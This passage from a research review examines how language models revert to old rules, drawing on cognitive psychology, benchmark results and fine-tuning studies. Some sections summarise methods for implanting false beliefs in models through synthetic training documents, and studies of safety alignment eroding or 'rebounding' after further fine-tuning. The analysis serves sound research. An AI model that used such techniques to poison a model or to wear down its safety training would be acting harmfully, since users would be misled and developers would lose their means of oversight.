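| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 89% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 94% | 94% |

With reasoning, the two Qwen models recognized the condition more often but still gave far fewer right answers. This supports prediction 3, that models often still have the new rule when they revert. But the 80 puzzles are variations on only ten basic ideas, so a few of those ideas could account for much of the difference between models.

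Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 51 per cent. The same limit lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73 to 29 per cent. The researchers also told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. The best of three versions of this statement raised accuracy on the altered problems to 43 per cent without lowering it on the originals.

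Reasoning sometimes reduces these errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on riddles and logic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured thinking reliably helped but didn't close the gap. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), every model did better on 97 well-known puzzles than on versions whose answers should have been obvious, so difficulty can't explain the errors.

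More reasoning may help a model that hasn't yet noticed the condition and harm one that uses the extra reasoning to justify ignoring it. *TuringSpace* (2026) describes the second pattern in models that reason at length about CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The models formed wrong beliefs in their first steps, and more than four-fifths of their reasoning then built on those beliefs. They often assumed that a puzzle worked in the usual way, although nothing on the screen indicated this. Some invented evidence for the wrong belief, especially after working out a correct alternative. The chess players whose eyes stayed on the familiar checkmate showed a similar bias.

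Some of these errors are reasonable guesses about what the user meant. Someone who asks how many offspring infertile rabbits will have may well have mistyped the puzzle. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a mistake isn't wrong in itself. A model could answer the question as written and point out the possible mistake, but these models answered a different question.

Familiar patterns also cause errors when the prompt contains no unusual instruction. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to come too. Average accuracy on questions with unstated physical constraints like this was 40 per cent. Models have learned that a car wash needs a car, but walking is usually the right advice for a short distance. No new rule has been taught or stated, so these errors are closer to mental set than to reversion.

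### Instructions against habit

Training also gives models habits of style and format, and *Inverse IFEval* (2025) introduced a set of instructions that run against them. One such habit is explaining an answer before giving it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, still wrote out reasoning in 99.9 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions. In five models that let users turn reasoning off completely, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised compliance from near zero to about 40 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

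So the habit was useful, and giving it up had a drawback. This fits prediction 6, that an old method persists most when it still works, but the study didn't compare it with an equally strong habit that had stopped being useful. Models also gave bare answers more readily when the prompt listed the options than when they had to produce their own answer.

### Medical questions with a trap

Medical training gives people strong reflexes, and medical text may do the same to models. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar response seems right but is wrong. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert. That would normally call for a brain scan to look for bleeding, but this patient was born without a brain. The right answer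 is to gather more information.

The researchers tried to rule out lack of knowledge as the cause of errors by keeping only questions that most of a panel of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer. Five other physicians took the test and averaged 66 per cent. In the journal version of the study, which first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, the best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50, and OpenAI's o1 at 48. In one answer, o1 followed the usual practice of rechecking a doubtful blood pressure reading and wrongly claimed that special cuffs exist for measuring it on the forehead.

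Much of the same team repeated the test a year later with newer models. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75 per cent. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning did not differ reliably from the physicians' 66 per cent. Models without reasoning still did poorly. In this test, more reasoning went with fewer reversions, the opposite of the Qwen models' results on altered puzzles.

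The improvement from about 50 to 75 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison with physicians is less certain. The reported range of 74 to 76 per cent for Claude's score mainly reflects differences between repeated runs on the same questions. With only 100 questions, a different set could easily shift the score by several points. The questions and answers had also been public since the first study, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

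Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong. Claude was consistently right on 11 of them and consistently wrong on 5. The researchers take this as a sign that strong models may be less prone to mental set than people. But choosing questions that physicians missed guarantees the physicians a low score. Even DeepSeek-R1, which scored well below the physicians overall, was consistently right on 9 of the 20. A fair comparison would also examine the questions that models missed and physicians got right.

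A larger test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), produced less favourable results. It uses 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the details that distinguish two diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96 per cent of them valid. Because the same model diagnoses both patients, the researchers can restrict the test to cases where it got the first one right. The last three columns of the table show the models' diagnoses of the second patient in those cases.

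| Model | First patient right | Kept the first diagnosis | Switched to the right one | Gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

Claude kept the first diagnosis less often than GPT-5 but was no more likely to find the right one. Chen and colleagues' main measure covers only how often a model kept the first diagnosis, which makes Claude look more flexible than it was.

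The way they chose the cases casts doubt on their conclusion that better models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to miss contrary evidence. They kept only patients for whom the probabilities of the two competing diagnoses differed by less than half a percentage point in the source data, so neither diagnosis was much more familiar than the other. A model that overlooked the deciding details and judged by overall resemblance would give both patients the same diagnosis, even if no old rule influenced it. In more than 35 per cent of its errors, GPT-5 did ignore the key symptoms altogether.

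In one medical test, the patient has no brain. This is hard to overlook once a model considers the patient's condition at all, and strong reasoning models now usually do. The other test, telling two similar diseases apart by a few symptoms, also takes careful reading and medical knowledge, so failures on it are weaker evidence of mental set.

### A stated rule that stops paying off

A rule can also come from the prompt and later stop working. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026), four models played rock-paper-scissors, choosing in each round whether to face Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, a model that chose Sam won 70 per cent of the time, tied 15 per cent and lost 15 per cent. The odds then reversed without warning, and Alex was the better choice for the next 40 rounds. In half the conditions, the prompt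 said at the start that Sam wasn't very good at the game.

All four models adapted less when given this description. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast kept choosing Sam almost every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash responded more to the change. Turning on longer reasoning made little difference overall, and its effect varied between models. Instructions had a similar effect on students in the button-pressing experiments.

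The losses gave the models plenty of evidence that the odds had changed. Suppose that after the reversal, playing Sam loses 70 per cent of the time and wins 15. Each loss is 4.7 times as probable under the new odds as under the old ones, and each win is equally strong evidence in the other direction. By the Bayesian calculation used earlier, about eight rounds would on average outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a change. Forty rounds should be more than enough if the model allows for a change in the odds. Otherwise, it may treat any number of losses as bad luck.

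This bears on prediction 6, which would be wrong if seeing an old method fail made no difference. It made almost no difference to GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast when the prompt had described Sam as weak. But that description was still in the prompt during the second half, and a model trained to trust its user may give such a statement more weight than a run of results. In the coin-flip experiments, Gupta and colleagues found nearly the opposite in models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

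Models do better when they have to discover the rule themselves, at least if they know that it will change. Researchers have tested this using versions of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the feedback after each card is always accurate. Early results conflicted. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model performed well below people, and that perseverative errors didn't become rarer as a model spent more turns under the new rule. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported that models could switch rules as well as people do.

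A newer comparison, by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models and 11 people the same task. A hidden rule changed after five correct choices in a row. The score for each rule was

score = 5 / number of guesses needed to complete the rule

and rules that a player never completed counted as zero. People averaged 0.84 when they could see all their earlier choices, as the models could, which corresponds to about six guesses per rule. With the cards described in words, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. Of the three abilities the researchers tested, this was the one where models did best.

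When shown pictures of the cards, weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by going back to a rule that the feedback had ruled out. Only the second kind of error resembles perseveration, and the researchers counted a return to any rejected rule, not just the previously correct one. Notes that restated the current guess and the feedback seemed to help in the hardest version with pictures, though the evidence falls just short of the usual standard.

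Perseveration in the rock-paper-scissors game therefore doesn't mean that models are generally unable to change rules. The two tasks differ in several ways. For example, the game's feedback is partly random, and nobody warns the models of a change. The clearest evidence that the stated rule matters comes from the game experiment itself, where the same models played with and without the description of Sam.

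### Old function names in code

Changes to software libraries provide a natural experiment on rules learned in training, because programmers make the changes for their own reasons and release notes record what changed and when. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) used these changes to test whether models complete code with deprecated functions, which still work but which a library's developers advise against using. All the models tested did so, and how often depended partly on the surrounding code.

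According to Ashik and colleagues, the rate in that study was 25 to 38 per cent across eight Python libraries. Liu and colleagues quote 37.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. These rates come from a test of 145 functions that all had replacements, so they don't measure how often old names appear in ordinary code. The models tested are also several generations old.

Liu and colleagues later reused the 145 functions with three small coding models. They collected real code in which a programmer had called the new function, cut it off at the call and had each model complete it five times. Although the programmer had chosen the new name, each model wrote the old one at least once for 76 or more of the 145 functions. These counts don't give an error rate, because one old name in many completions was enough for a function to be counted.

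Telling a model about a change helps, but less than one might expect. When Ashik and colleagues gave 11 models a short note on a change, 75 per cent of the resulting programs adopted it at least in part, for instance by calling the recommended function. Only 43 per cent of those programs ran, so just under a third of all the programs both adopted the change and ran. When the models were also given the full documentation, 66 per cent of the adopting programs ran.

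Only 16 per cent of the programs that didn't adopt the change were intrusions, meaning they used the old function. Another 42 per cent left out the function they were supposed to use, and others called functions that don't exist. If these shares apply to prompts with only the short note, models went back to the old function in about 4 per cent of all programs. The rate would be nearer 6 or 7 per cent if we exclude new functions, which have no old version to go back to.

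This counts against prediction 2, that most of the extra errors are intrusions, at least for code. But the count may have missed some intrusions. Wrong arguments were the most common reason that adopting programs failed to run, accounting for 27 per cent of failures. Nearly half of the changes alter an existing function, so a program could call the right function but pass it an argument that only the old version accepted. Separating such errors from ordinary mistakes would require comparing each wrong argument with the older documentation.

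The researchers also asked models to reason before writing or to check their code afterwards. Among programs that adopted the new function, these steps together raised the share that ran by 11 percentage points, but they hardly changed how many programs adopted it. Checking helped more than reasoning first, and its benefit was largest for altered and newly added functions. If reversion had been the main problem, the benefit should have been largest for retired functions, because the researchers had told the model to make sure, when checking, that the old function didn't appear. The check therefore seems to have corrected misuse of the new function more than reversion to the old one.

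### Missing the new name or failing to use it

A model that writes `applymap` may never have learned that pandas renamed it `map`, or may have learned this but still used the old name. Rates of deprecated calls in code completion combine both cases. A model's training cut-off date separates them only roughly, because text from before the cut-off may contain very little about a recent change.

Repeated completions give better evidence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the model wrote both `torch.norm` and the newer `torch.linalg.norm` for the same code. Its training had clearly included the new name, so unfamiliarity with that name doesn't explain why it used the old one. It may still not have learned that `torch.linalg.norm` replaces `torch.norm`, which a direct question could settle.

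The study also found that it was considerably harder to train models to stop using functions deprecated after their training data ended than functions deprecated earlier. One possible reason is that training data from before a change contains only approving uses of the old name, while later data also includes warnings and replacements. The two groups of functions may also differ in other ways, such as how common they are.

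A clear and complete note about the change in the prompt rules out the first explanation, ignorance. If a model then writes `map`, it had probably lacked the information or not learned it well enough. If it still writes `applymap`, it has reverted to the old rule. If it writes `map` with the wrong arguments, it may have needed the full documentation, as was apparently the case for many of the programs in the test by Ashik and colleagues.

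Even then, measuring interference from errors made after a note requires a control, such as the newly added functions. Suppose 70 per cent of programs used a renamed function correctly and 80 per cent correctly used a new function of equal difficulty. Interference would account for 10 of the 30 percentage points lost on the renamed function, and the other 20 would come from the general difficulty of writing code from unfamiliar documentation.

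## Fine-tuning over earlier training

A neural network trained on one task and then another usually loses much of what it learned first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, a form of retroactive interference. It is the strongest reason to doubt that old learning in a model's weights blocks new learning there.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums involving two. As it learned the new sums, it soon stopped giving correct answers to the old ones. They also simulated Barnes and Underwood's experiment, in which people learned new adjectives for familiar nonsense syllables. After twenty trials on the new list, people could still recall about half of the old adjectives, whereas the network lost nearly all of them within a few trials.

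Language models forget too, though usually less. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each to follow instructions, then tested them on six tasks that measure general ability. All four got worse. Among models that fitted the new data equally well, those trained with a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each training step, had forgotten more.

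Forgetting can also be severe when the new material is narrow. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B to believe five false claims. The model's belief score rose from 9.8 to 92.8 out of 100, while its general capability score fell from 78.9 to 63.6. Grafting the beliefs on from another saved copy of the model produced a belief score of 81.8 and left capability at 78.1, so most of the damage came from the training method rather than the beliefs.

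In all these cases, the latest training mostly overrides earlier training. Proactive interference could still occur alongside the forgetting, as it does in people, but a fine-tuned model sometimes giving an old answer is not enough to show it.

### Three things called reversion

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to write `map` instead of `applymap`, but the model still sometimes writes `applymap`. "Reversion" could refer to any of three problems, each with a different human counterpart.

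| Problem | In the renamed-function case | Human counterpart | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | The model needs more examples to learn `map` than to learn a name that replaces nothing | Proactive interference during learning | Count the examples needed for each name |
| Return after further training | The model learns `map`, trains on something else, and goes back to `applymap` | Spontaneous recovery | Compare old-name errors before and after the further training |
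| Narrow learning | The model writes `map` in code like its fine-tuning examples and `applymap` elsewhere | Renewal | Try unfamiliar code without further training |

Spontaneous recovery is the loosest match, because in a model the old name returns only after further training, not with time alone. That training weakens the new name, which is retroactive interference. The result can still look the same as recovery in people, which Mensink and Raaijmakers also attribute to the new answer weakening relative to the old one.

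A model can have one of these problems without the others. It might learn `map` from a few examples and lose it just as quickly, or learn it slowly and then use it everywhere.

### Strong beliefs and new facts

The best evidence of slow learning comes from attempts to give models false beliefs. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. The claims ranged from plausible, such as an invented decision by a golfer, to absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

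A model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Additional documents helped most with the absurd claims, which also needed more varied documents. When the researchers kept the amount of training constant but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, belief in plausible claims stayed about the same, while belief in one of the absurd claims fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

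Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures of belief after training. The more strongly a model favoured the true answer beforehand, the less fully it adopted the false one, as prediction 1 implies.

However, an absurd claim also conflicts with more of the model's other knowledge than a plausible one does, apart from any difference in the strength of the old answer. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, planetary orbits and much else in physics would change. Memory researchers avoid this problem by using arbitrary word pairs, since answering "house" with "lease" instead of "rent" contradicts nothing else a person knows.

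A cleaner test would teach the model two equally plausible facts, one that replaces an old answer and one that doesn't. The set's claims about events after the model's training data ended had no old answer to replace, but they can't serve as the control because many were already plausible to the model before fine-tuning.

### Networks that stop learning well

Earlier training can also make a network slower to learn new things that don't contradict what it already learned, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a 2024 paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of image, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. With standard training, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th pair, about the same as a much simpler network with no hidden layers.

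Each task used new kinds of images, so the network wasn't replacing an old answer with a new one. The closest human counterpart is learning later lists less well. Loftus and Patterson's surprise test was evidence against this in people, but Dohare's networks did learn later tasks less well.

Most research on loss of plasticity has used small networks or systems that learn by trial and error, according to Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examined weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at each training step. Across 216 fine-tuned models, those with stronger weight decay in pretraining did better after fine-tuning, and a model's performance before fine-tuning only partly predicted its performance afterwards. Pretraining can thus affect later learning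 through the general condition of the weights, regardless of which rules the model learned.

### Longer pretraining

If old learning blocks new learning, a model with more pretraining might be harder to fine-tune. Springer and colleagues tested this with saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same conversations, the copy with more pretraining did about 3 per cent worse than the other on a test of following instructions and 2 per cent worse on science questions. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

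The poorer instruction-following could reflect proactive interference, since fine-tuning taught that skill. The science questions measure abilities learned in pretraining, so the loss there is forgetting. The effect is also limited to certain models. A 7-billion-weight version of OLMo didn't show it when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, though it might with more.

A simpler experiment suggests why the small model got worse. Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on different amounts of text, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more text. The noise contained no new rule, so this damage can't come from an old rule competing with a new one. Longer pretraining seems to make models more easily damaged by any change to their weights.

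Rofin and colleagues similarly conclude that overtrained models learn new material more easily and forget old material more, which is nearly the opposite of proactive interference. They attribute this to the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, which was pretrained mostly at a constant learning rate, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

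This timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that the falling learning rate is the cause, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. The falling rate may also be only part of the explanation. In the noise experiment, the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of every run, yet models with longer pretraining were still more sensitive.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that OLMo-1B suffered less from overtraining when the switch from pretraining to fine-tuning was gradual, or when some pretraining text stayed in the training mix (called replay). *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changing pretraining so that later updates disturb the model less.

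None of this tests prediction 1 directly, because a model pretrained for longer has seen more of everything, including text that uses new rules. To find out whether practice with an old rule makes that rule harder to replace, researchers would have to vary how often it appears and keep the rest of the training the same.

### The spring analogy

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that earlier training limits the effect of fine-tuning. Alignment here means fine-tuning a model to behave as its developers intend, for example to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. The paper argues that language models are "elastic", meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

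The argument starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, by giving short codes to likely tokens and longer ones to unlikely tokens. With an ideal code, the number of bits needed for a text is

code length = −Σ log₂ p(token | the text before it)

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Better predictions give shorter codes, so code length measures how well a model fits a dataset. Pretraining minimises essentially the same quantity.

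Next, Ji and colleagues consider three datasets: a very large one that stands for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment and a tiny one for any later fine-tuning. They ask how the model's fit to the two larger datasets changes as the tiny one grows. Their theorem states that each change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, up to a constant factor:

change in fit to alignment data ≈ constant × (size of pretraining data / size of alignment data) × change in fit to pretraining data

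If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, a little further training changes the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, and the softer spring stretches further:

force = k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂

Here k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. A large dataset acts like a stiff spring and a small one like a soft spring, so a disturbance mostly affects what the model learned from the small dataset.

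The argument is weak because the theorem describes a single model of all three datasets combined, whereas fine-tuning happens in sequence. Suppose 999,000 scripts use `applymap` and 1,000 use `map`. A model that fits the combined scripts as well as possible gives `map` a probability of 0.1 per cent. A model that trains on the old scripts first and then only on the new ones can come to write `map` almost every time. The theorem leaves out the order of training, which is decisive in catastrophic forgetting.

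Fine-tuning clearly changes how language models behave, which also counts against a literal reading of the combined model. On that reading, the alignment data would be such a small part of the total that it would barely affect behaviour even at first.

The direction of the change is also a problem. The 2024 text subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but it interprets a rise as a worse one. This doesn't affect the comparison of sizes, but it makes the theorem weak support for the claim that later training makes a model lose its alignment. The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on experiments.

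### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One, "resistance", is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and vice versa.

Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers produced a lower training loss, meaning a better fit, than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on a dataset of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 for training the last copy on the first copy's answers and 0.235 for the reverse. Some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

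The results are strikingly consistent, but the two directions use different target answers. If earlier copies write more predictable text, any model will fit it with a lower loss, whether or not it tends to revert. The researchers could have ruled this out by comparing each loss with the lowest achievable on those answers, or by counting the training steps needed to reach the same behaviour.

"Rebound" means that a model returns to its earlier behavior faster the further fine-tuning has moved it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started out the most positive, but they changed fastest once they saw negative reviews and ended up more negative than the others. The change slowed after the initial drop. Experiments with safe and unsafe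 answers showed a similar pattern.

Part of this follows from how training works. When a model assigns the next token a probability of p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the next token is a negative word, training raises the word's score almost twice as much in a model that assigns it a probability of 0.01 as in one that assigns it 0.5. A strongly positive model should therefore change quickly at first even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. This doesn't explain the more interesting result, that it ends up more negative than the others.

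The negative reviews also taught the opposite of what the models had just learned, so ordinary retroactive interference would produce a decline. When the researchers trained on negative reviews first, the same pattern appeared in the other direction. This is consistent with a return to pretrained behaviour if the pretrained model lies between the two extremes, but equally consistent with a model that follows its latest data.

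Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Work on overtraining suggests another explanation for the effect of pretraining. If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change, negative reviews will affect it more even if it has no tendency to return to its earlier behavior.

### Training on unrelated material

Testing for the return of an old rule requires later training that doesn't itself teach that rule. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000, chosen by gradient size, which measures how strongly training on an example would change the weights.

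They then measured how far each model's predictions were from the aligned model's and from the pretrained model's. A smaller number means more similar predictions.

| Model | Examples used | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | strongest push | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | medium push | 0.18 | 0.17 |
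| Llama-3.1-8B | strongest push | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | medium push | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Examples with a stronger push left both models further from the aligned version and closer to the pretrained one. With examples that had a medium push, the models kept 83 and 88 per cent of their original score for the robustness of their safety training, compared with 73 and 78 per cent with random examples.

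This is better evidence of a return than the film reviews, because nobody chose the examples to teach the opposite behaviour. But a model that moves away from its aligned state may get closer to its pretrained state by accident, so Bach and colleagues also checked whether the strongest examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. In parts of the last layer, the strongest examples did this slightly more than medium ones, with similarity scores of 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen. In the middle layers, they did it no more than medium ones. The researchers call this preliminary support.

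A model that performs worse after further training has not necessarily returned to an old rule. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95 per cent of the test problems. After further training on everyday instructions, the version trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4 to 86.0 per cent, while the other stayed at about 95.

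The original model, without any training on solutions, scored 94.7 per cent and hardly changed after the same instructions. So the version that fell to 86 per cent had become worse than the model it started from, rather than going back to its old behaviour.

Repeating the same texts caused the damage. A third version was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution almost every time, and it lost nothing. The damage also depended on which weights the later training changed. Sheikh had trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. When the later training used a new adapter instead of continuing the old one, the version trained on repeated solutions was undamaged.

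Five more training updates on reasoning restored nearly all of the lost performance. Sheikh concludes that the training had suppressed the skill without erasing it, much as Delprato's participants could still recover "unlearned" words. But the original model could already solve these problems, so the quick recovery may reflect abilities from pretraining more than anything left over from the repeated solutions.

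Neither Bach nor Sheikh included the control needed to test prediction 5, a comparable task with no old rule. To add it, researchers would teach a model both a replacement for `applymap` and an entirely new function, train it on something unrelated, and check whether its performance drops more on the replacement.

### New rules that hold only in some settings

The evidence is stronger that old and new answers can coexist in the weights, and that which one the model gives depends on the question. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems. With no further training, it could also identify the law as false when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it.

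Plausible claims held up much better. They mostly survived even when the researchers told the model it had just trained on something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Longer reasoning, tested in Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference. These tests show that a belief can survive challenges in a prompt, but not whether it would survive another round of training.

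The wording of the training data also affects how much of the old answer remains. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 news events. Afterwards, the models gave the false version when asked. To see whether the true one was still there, the researchers used a linear probe that scores statements as true or false from the model's internal activity:

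surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

A value well above zero means that the model still represents the true version as more truthful. Training data that instructed the model to assert the false version often left the true version with the higher score. Data that described a world in which the false version had happened, along with its consequences, pushed the value below zero in most cases, so the false version had displaced the true one more fully.

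The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often when more of the true version survived the instructed training, with a correlation of 0.96 on one of two tests. An old answer that stays in the weights may therefore affect much more than the fact in question, though a correlation across 12 facts can't show that the old answer causes the misaligned ones.

How much of the old answer seems to survive also depends on the measure. In a related experiment, models fine-tuned on wrong answers to mathematics, trivia and other questions wrote wrong answers when they answered freely but still preferred the right ones in multiple choice. The probe distinguished the trained answers from the truth less accurately. Barnes and Underwood had people write both adjectives to avoid a similar problem.

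A developer can also tie a new belief to a particular cue on purpose. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept a claim when a tag in the prompt stated it. This worked better than stating the claim to a model without that training, but under repeated challenges the models abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs trained in without a tag. That second comparison is uneven, because the tagged claims had about 200 to 500 documents each and the untagged ones had 10,000.

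Narrow learning is a practical problem for companies that train models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow settings.

This resembles renewal, but in renewal a specific old response returns, such as a rat's fear of a tone. A model that behaves badly in an unfamiliar setting may be following an old rule from pretraining, or may never have learned how the new rule applies there. These causes are easy to tell apart when a function has been renamed, because a model that reverts writes the old name, `applymap`. With a trait such as honesty, researchers would have to record how the model behaved in that setting before alignment training, then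 check whether the same behavior returns.

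## Remedies at the moment of use: changed cues, instructions to forget and redirected attention

People can sometimes overcome interference without learning anything more, if they are given a better cue or told to forget the old material. Such remedies are attractive for language models because most users can change a prompt but can't retrain the model.

### Changes of category

In the Brown-Peterson task, recall drops over the first few trials. Delos Wickens found that it recovers when the kind of word changes, an effect psychologists call release from interference. In one experiment, one group heard names of fruits on every trial, while other groups heard professions or meats for three trials and then fruits on the fourth. Recall improved on the fourth trial in the groups that switched.

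The switch might help people learn the new words, because a change catches their attention, or it might help them retrieve the words later. Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972), in *Retrieval cues and release from proactive inhibition*, separated these explanations with a smaller change, such as from wild flowers to garden flowers. People showed release if they had the specific cue, "garden flowers", but not if they had only the general category. The specific cue worked even for people who got it only at recall, so it must have helped them retrieve the words rather than learn them.

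Changing the material is therefore not always enough. The person also needs a cue that fits the new words but not the old ones. Gerald Tehan and Michael Humphreys later found that interference arises when the recall cue fits both.

### Separate names and clearer questions

In a prompt, the closest equivalent of a new category is a different name for the old values. GPT-4o nearly always failed on Guo and colleagues' dialogues with 256 old identifiers, but it made no errors when the earlier updates belonged to a different record.

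This supports prediction 4, that making the new material different in kind reduces reversion. However, using a different record is a bigger change than most users can make. Someone whose delivery route changes in May could label the two versions "route until April" and "route from May", but both labels contain the word "route" and apply to much the same question. The experiment doesn't show whether such a small difference would help. In people, the change from wild to garden flowers produced no release from interference without a specific cue.

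The specific cue also has a counterpart in a more precise question about what to look for. Guo and colleagues tried this on the 600 preference dialogues in which the user says late in the conversation that they are "still thinking about" an old choice. They reworded the question to ask for the latest explicit update and to state that later mentions of earlier choices didn't count. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80 to 89 per cent, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the words "earlier choices" may have drawn Qwen towards the old values, but this is only a guess, because the new question differed from the original in other ways too.

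### Removing old text

A user can delete old values from a prompt, which isn't possible with a list in a person's memory. This works very well when only the current state remains, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with the warehouse logs. But someone first has to work out that state from the log, which was the hard part for the models.

Removing a single mention of an old value does less, and labelling it as outdated may work just as well. In the same 600 dialogues, Qwen was right 374 times when Guo and colleagues replaced the late remark with neutral text, and 375 times when they labelled the old choice as no longer current. It gave fewer old values with the neutral text but made more mistakes of other kinds. GPT-4o did slightly better with the label, at 98.5 per cent against 95. The label may have helped because the dialogues still contained the original statement of the old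 value, and the label made clear that this value no longer applied.

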